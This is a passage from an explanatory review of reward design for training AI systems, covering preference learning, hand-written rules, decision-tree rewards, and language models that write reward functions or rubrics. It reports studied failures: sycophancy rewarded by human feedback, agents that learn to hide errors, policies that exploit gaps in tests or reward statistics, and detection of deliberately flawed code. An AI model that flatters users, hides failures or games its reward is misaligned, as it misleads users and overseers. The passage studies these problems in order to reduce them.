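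Neither remedy does much to reduce sycophancy, since a user can read a flattering answer in full and still like it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from more representative groups and reweighting the data so that agreement isn't rewarded where the user needs correcting. The small margin in Community Alignment suggests the choice of people and instructions matters. But the three datasets also contain different questions and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that choice.

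### Assistance from models and delayed judgement

Language models can also help the judge, for example by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or breaking a task into smaller parts. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which a model, instead of a person, supplies the feedback.

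Assistance can uncover the edge case that a student's tests missed, but it works only if the assistant notices errors that the judge overlooks and reports them accurately. An assistant trained on the same kind of approval may have the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues note that few studies had tested assistance on subtle errors that mislead people.

Researchers tried to detect flawed programs automatically by adapting a detector that reads a model's internal activations. The detector had been almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from a model trained with ordinary feedback methods. Success at catching deliberately planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a method will catch faults that arise during training.

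People can also wait to judge until they know the outcome. A user who rates the installation after trying to open the program will give a hidden failure −12, and hiding errors will then earn only 5.6. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A flattered user may give a thumbs-up and regret following the advice a month later.

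Waiting for the outcome before collecting feedback takes time, and by then many other things may have contributed to the outcome. Some people never find out that the advice was bad. A user who gives up a promising plan because a chatbot endorsed their doubts won't see how the plan would have turned out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences so that feedback can benefit from hindsight without the wait. The quality of the feedback then depends on the simulation, and a simulator that predicts good outcomes from bad advice will make the error worse.

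### Whether written rules escape these errors

A program that compares an answer with a stored one isn't swayed by flattery or by the argument around the answer. But a rule checks only what its author thought to check. Suppose a hand-written reward for the installation agent gives 10 points for a success message, subtracts 10 for an error message and subtracts 3 for the delay of checking first. Hiding errors then earns 8 points, while preventing them earns 7. This rule treats an empty log as harmless, just as a completely trusting user would.

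Wen and colleagues used a written rule as the reward in their programming experiment because they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. They studied how the students checked programs and found that the students mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the rule gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The rule agreed with the students' judgements almost as well as the students agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The rule and the students' checks had the same gap, and the policy learned to exploit it. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the programs improved and misled people far less often.

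Rubrics can explicitly reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on rubrics for 20 values and on rubrics for the opposite of each value. For all 20, the rubric that promoted the value led to more inappropriate agreement than the rubric for its opposite, averaging 39.9% compared with 36.9%. The gap grew steadily during training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000.

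The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce it. Of twenty values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice. A rubric also needs a verifier, which makes its own mistakes.

Training a model with a rule unrelated to sycophancy may allow sycophancy to increase. In the study by Yang and colleagues, two of the models had a final stage of training on verifiable rewards. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, this stage raised one model's score from 81.8% to 93.5%, a bigger increase than training on comparisons caused in any of the nine cases. The other model's scores rose by at most 1.5 points, so verifiable rewards don't always have this effect.

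One advantage of written rules is that people can read them. Anyone who reads the social harmony rubric can see the problem and delete the line, while Sharma and colleagues had to analyse 15,000 comparisons to find a similar tendency in preference data. The policy's behaviour also can't sway an author who finishes a rule before training. But most designers tune rewards by trial and error, and if they watch only the log, they may well settle on a reward that trains the agent to hide its failures.

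## Templates whose parts are learned from preferences

A reward template is easy to read but hard to write well, while a reward network trained on comparisons is hard to inspect. Several methods are meant to combine the benefits of both: a designer writes part of the reward, and the rest is learned from comparisons. These methods differ in how much the designer must specify in advance.

### Learning only the weights

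The method closest to hand tuning keeps the designer's features but learns their weights from human comparisons. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues did this for simulated driving in 2017, choosing each question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. Shi and Knox propose a version that directly calculates the best way to divide the remaining weights instead of sampling many candidates.

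If $\Phi$ lists a trajectory's feature totals, a person who prefers trajectory $a$ to trajectory $b$ has weights that satisfy

$$w \cdot [\Phi(a) - \Phi(b)] > 0.$$

Each answer eliminates every set of weights on one side of a flat boundary. A good question puts that boundary through the middle of the remaining region, so either answer eliminates about half of it.

The cup robot's template has a penalty of $c$ per second and $p$ for passing over the laptop. Only the ratio $p/c$ matters, so one can draw each possible reward as a direction between 0° (only time matters) and 90° (only the laptop matters). The two penalties are equal at the midpoint, 45°. To learn which side of the midpoint the owner's reward is on, the robot asks whether the owner would rather have a 5-second delivery around the laptop or a 4-second delivery over it. An owner whose true ratio is 4 would choose the 5-second delivery.

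| Question | Ratio at the cut | Owner prefers | Ratios left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds around, or 4 seconds over | 1 | around | above 1 |
| 6.4 seconds around, or 4 seconds over | 2.4 | around | above 2.4 |
| 9 seconds around, or 4 seconds over | 5 | over | 2.4 to 5 |

Any ratio between 2 and 5 ranks the three original routes as the owner does, so three answers are enough. The third answer also sets the upper limit on the laptop penalty, which hand tuning can miss.

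With $n$ weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log \kappa$, where $\kappa = nR/\epsilon$, $R$ is the size of the initial region and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For eight weights, with $R = 1$ and an error of 0.01, $n \log \kappa$ is about 53. Cutting the error to 0.001 raises it only to 72. The actual number of questions also depends on a constant factor that the bound does not specify. Shi and Knox report no experiments.

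Their questions describe invented outcomes instead of showing recorded behaviour, so the designer can round the numbers and place each cut exactly. But the questions mention only what is already in the template. If the template contains only time, the robot can only ask whether the owner prefers four seconds or six, and the owner will sensibly say four. A video might have shown the owner the laptop, which the template leaves out.

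Shi and Knox also propose a remedy for overlapping features. The designer draws a diagram of which features cause which others, which is possible only if somebody knows the causes. An algorithm then picks a minimal set of features that accounts for all of them. For example, if collisions are the only cause of repair costs, a penalty for collisions covers both.

### When answers contradict each other

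If the owner prefers B to A on Monday and A to B on Tuesday, the first answer requires $p > 2c$ and the second requires $p < 2c$, so no weights satisfy both. Shi and Knox avoid this by never asking a question whose answer follows from earlier answers, which ensures that some weights always fit all the answers.

It doesn't guarantee that the weights are right. Suppose the owner mistakenly chooses the 4-second delivery over the laptop on the first question. The method then permanently discards every ratio above 1, including the true one. All later answers will push the estimate up towards 1, none will contradict the mistake, and the robot will carry cups over the laptop.

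The owner is likely to make mistakes because questions that split the region evenly tend to compare options of nearly equal value. If the owner's true penalties are half a point per second and two points for the laptop, and errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1, the owner has only a 35% chance of answering all three questions correctly. Asking about ten deliveries at a time would make the differences in value ten times as large, but people may find such questions harder to judge.

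The alternative is to keep a probability for every set of weights and never rule any of them out completely. After each answer, the algorithm updates

$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto \sigma\big(w \cdot [\Phi(\text{preferred}) - \Phi(\text{rejected})]\big)\, p(w).$$

Suppose the time penalty is known and the robot starts by assigning equal probability to laptop penalties of 0 and 2. One answer favouring B over A raises the probability of a penalty of 2 to 73%, and a contradictory answer returns it to 50%. If four answers out of five favour B, it reaches 95%. The robot needs more questions than it would if it treated every answer as correct, but it can recover from a wrong one.

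Questions chosen only for how much information they provide can be strange. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) show one that asks the user to choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. They instead picked two plausible but different sets of weights and showed the best trajectory for each, so that both options looked like something a driver might want.

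Learning the weights removes the need to guess them, but it doesn't ensure a good policy. In Muslimani and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment, weights learned from human comparisons did worse than the default weights for the same features.

### Decision trees and the price of legibility

A designer can specify less of the reward by supplying a long list of measurements and using comparisons to learn which ones matter and how. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) does this with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf with a fixed reward.

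Their algorithm first uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each complete flight a score. A leaf's reward is the average score per time step of the flights that passed through it, weighted by how long each flight spent there. The algorithm keeps adding the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, then removes tests that contribute little.

They compared these trees with neural networks on three simulated jet-handling tasks, using 1,000 comparisons per run. The table shows how much performance each learned reward lost relative to the true reward, where 0% means no loss and 100% means performance no better than random. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

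| Task | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Join another jet's flight path | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Chase an erratic jet | −3.0% | 4.0% |
| Approach a runway | 1.4% | 5.0% |

Using the tree therefore lowered performance by about 4 to 12 percentage points. The tree did worst on the task whose true reward is a simple weighted sum, perhaps because a tree can only approximate a smooth slope with steps. With either kind of reward, performance did not drop much when up to about 20% of the answers were wrong.

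In return, an engineer can find specific faults. The best tree for the chasing task had 17 leaves. It had learned the safe altitude of 50 exactly, and its agent flew below that in only 8 of 500 flights. It had not learned the ideal following distance of 20, because its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It also used features absent from the true reward, a sign of causal confusion. One leaf gave a good reward for being very far from the other jet, and Bewley and colleagues could trace this to a single moment in one otherwise excellent flight. With a neural network, such an error might stay hidden until a policy exploited it.

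The trees still depended on 30 features that the researchers had chosen with aerospace engineers, and that list included everything the true rewards used. The comparisons were also simulated, so the study doesn't show whether a tree built from real pilots' answers would be as small or as easy to understand.

### Adding a learned feature

A fixed list of features can make people look more alike than they are. Katz and colleagues note that when Sadigh and colleagues learned driving weights for several people, the resulting trajectories were almost indistinguishable. They therefore added one learned feature to four written ones, which covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions:

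$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 + w_4 f_4 + w_5 f_{\text{net}}.$$

A small neural network calculates $f_{\text{net}}$ from the car's sideways position, heading, speed, and distance from another car. Training on a person's comparisons adjusts the network and the weights together.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and validation, then 75 more for testing. The learned feature improved predictions of the test answers for 14 of the 15, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the written features already predicted best. The resulting trajectories varied more from person to person, and all but that driver's stayed on the road and avoided collisions. However, the researchers had used the written features alone to generate both the training and test questions, so the study provides little evidence about behaviour that those features would never favour.

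The network could still learn only from the inputs it was given. For one driver, the learned feature had the same value in front of the other car as behind it, because the input was the distance between the two cars, not the direction. When the researchers added an input that distinguished front from behind, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be ahead.

If the cup robot's designer never thought of laptops, a learned feature could supply the missing term, provided the network received the laptop's position. The owner could still read the hand-written terms, but could understand the learned one only by plotting its values. Katz and colleagues made such plots by holding some inputs fixed while varying others, which becomes harder as the number of inputs grows.

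### Asking people which features matter

People can often give a reason as well as a preference. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two options they prefer, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered to their choice. The researchers assume that features a person doesn't mention are irrelevant, and create extra comparisons by swapping those features between the two options while keeping the preference the same.

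If two options differ in six features and the person names only one, the other five can be swapped in 31 combinations. One answer then produces 32 comparisons, including the original, which is why the method helps most when few features matter.

But people don't always mention everything that matters. Suppose the cup's owner prefers a 4-second delivery around the laptop to a 10-second delivery over it, and gives only the laptop as the reason. Swapping the times creates a new comparison, labeled as if the owner prefers 10 seconds around the laptop to 4 seconds over it. With penalties of half a point per second and two points for passing over the laptop, those deliveries are worth −5 and −4, so the label is wrong. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair, but this doesn't prevent the error here.

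In simulations, their method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning did. They then had 36 people, 12 for each type of question, choose between mushrooms with features such as colour, smell and weight. The combined questions again produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. But the researchers had given participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study doesn't test whether people can report their own reasons accurately.

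People who answered the combined questions did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than people who only compared mushrooms. Those who compared every feature without describing which ones mattered did report more of both, although they had less to do than the combined group. This suggests that differences between the small groups may have affected the results, so the results are weak evidence that giving explanations takes no extra effort.

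Naming features removes some of the ambiguity in a plain comparison. If the owner says "the laptop", the robot can rule out speed as the reason for the objection. But the reward in these experiments is still a sum over known features, so an explanation can't add a missing feature.

### Letting a language model propose the template

A language model can also suggest the features. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024), a language model breaks a task into steps, lists what the robot should and shouldn't do at each step, and writes a reward function with adjustable numbers. Zeng, Mu and Shao don't trust it to choose those numbers. In an earlier Google DeepMind system that filled in reward templates, a language model set a robot dog's torso height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk, and when someone asked why, its reply described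 the value as arbitrary.

The algorithm therefore trains a policy, describes several of its attempts in words, and has the language model rank them. It then adjusts the numbers until the reward agrees with the ranking, using the same Bradley–Terry model that other methods apply to human preferences. Zeng, Mu and Shao report that training on nine simulated tasks went better with the adjusted numbers than with the initial ones. The method needs no human comparisons, but this also means that no person can object to a ranking. If the language model does not treat a cup above a laptop as a problem, it may leave the laptop out of the reward and then rank route A first.

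### From templates to reward code

Eureka, a system from 2023, dropped the fixed template altogether. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains a policy on each. It keeps the best reward function and gives the language model statistics on each part of the reward, which the model uses to write improved versions. The code can use any quantity in the simulator and combine quantities in any way.

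Eureka selects rewards by a numerical measure of success, so it only works for tasks where success can already be measured. The measure can also leave out how the robot succeeded. When the instruction was to push a package to a target while staying in contact with it, a policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package there, and the statistics given to the language model did not show the throw.

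Lee and colleagues use a model to score videos of the policy on each step of the instruction, and the model's comments guide the next revision. They report that the resulting policies followed instructions much more closely, although Eureka had higher success rates on some tasks. They measured instruction-following with GPT-4.1, so both the guidance and the main evidence that it worked came from machine judgments.

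*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's preferences to guide a language model that writes reward functions. In each of five rounds, the language model writes six reward functions and the system trains a policy on each. The person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the two corresponding reward functions, with records of how their parts changed during training and how the best reward has changed between rounds. It uses these to write six more.

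Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore need 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners needs another four, for a total of 49.

### What ICPL's 49 comparisons show

The main test replaced the person with a human-written score for each task, so the choices of best and worst were always correct. The language model had no access to this score. The researchers compared ICPL with three methods that train a reward model from scratch, and gave those methods up to 15,000 comparisons. All the methods did equally well on two of the nine tasks, and ICPL did better on the other seven.

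The table covers the five harder tasks that the researchers also tried with human volunteers. Higher scores are better. In the "no feedback" condition, the language model wrote 30 reward functions without receiving any preferences.

| Task | Best trained reward model, 15,000 comparisons | Language model, no feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
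| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The language model beat the trained reward models on all these tasks before it received any feedback. It started with a description of the task and the environment's code, which showed what each variable meant. It had also learned in training, for example, that an ant-shaped robot should be rewarded for moving forward, and its training data may have included published rewards for these widely used tasks. The other methods had to learn all of this from comparisons. The result therefore doesn't show that 49 comparisons contain as much information as 15,000, or that ICPL would have the same advantage on a task unlike anything in the language model's training data.

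The scoring also favours ICPL. Its score is the best result from five experiments, each of which trains 30 policies and keeps the best, while each of the other methods reports the best of five runs. Yu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ICPL's average over rounds was also better. The "no feedback" results are also the best of 30 policies, which a person would need 29 comparisons to find, so they are the fairer baseline for the effect of feedback. ICPL with simulated choices beat them by an average of 27% on these five tasks.

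In a test with five human volunteers, the average gain was 18%. Much of that average comes from the quadcopter task, where a tiny absolute difference counts as a 55% improvement. The other four tasks improved by an average of about 9%, and two of them by only about 1%. The human trials used GPT-4o, while the "no feedback" scores came from an older version of GPT-4, so the newer model may account for some of the gain.

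Human choices are most useful where no score exists. Two other volunteers guided ICPL in teaching a simulated humanoid to jump like a person. Early rewards often led it to lift one leg and push off with the other, which technically counts as a jump. After feedback, the humanoid lowered its body and used both legs. A clear majority of the people who compared this jump with the one learned without feedback preferred it.

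A person watching Eureka's humanoid would probably have rejected the thrown package, so ICPL can correct an error that success statistics miss. The reward also remains code that an engineer can read. But the person gives no reasons, and the language model has to guess them from two examples. If all six policies throw the package, picking the best and the worst won't reveal that throwing is wrong. The person also can't judge what the video doesn't show. The researchers left a robot-dog task out of the human trials because viewers couldn't tell whether the dog was following its commands.

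### Rubrics written from preference pairs

For a chatbot, the corresponding approach derives a rubric from pairs of responses that people have already compared. A rubric that a language model writes from the prompt alone is a guess at what matters, and it is often a long list of overlapping criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, deleted one or two criteria from each rubric in an existing dataset and retrained a reward model, whose accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

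Their system first has a large language model examine the preferred and rejected responses separately, quoting the text that supports each observation. The model then writes a short rubric that explains the difference. The system keeps the rubric only if a judge that follows it picks the dataset's preferred response. The researchers used 3,000 prompts to train a smaller model to write such rubrics for new pairs.

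In one case, a user asked for an executive summary of a company. One response was a short, complete paragraph. The other was a long report that had headings and broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge chose the long response because it looked thorough. The generated rubric required a complete summary and no unrequested headings, and with it the judge chose the short one.

Across three benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter judge picked the preferred answer 76.4% of the time without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained without the detailed comparison, and 85.8% with rubrics from the full method. Training the rubric generator on 12,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised accuracy only from 85.6% to 86.0%. On the part of one benchmark that tests for biases such as a preference for long answers, the full method scored 81.1%, compared with 54.3% for the best conventional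 reward model tested.

This method reduces guesswork and redundancy in rubric writing, but the filter tests whether a rubric reproduces a preference, not whether the preference was sound. If people preferred a flattering answer, a rubric that rewards flattery will pass, although a reader can still find and delete that criterion.

The rubric writer also receives both responses before it generates the criteria. That suits a judge choosing between two finished answers, but training a policy means scoring many new responses to the same prompt. Scores may not be comparable if the criteria change with every pair, but if the criteria stay fixed, the policy can learn to exploit whatever they omit. Liu and colleagues tested their rubrics only for judging and left policy training to future work, so their results don't show whether these shorter rubrics would resist reward hacking better than the long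 ones.
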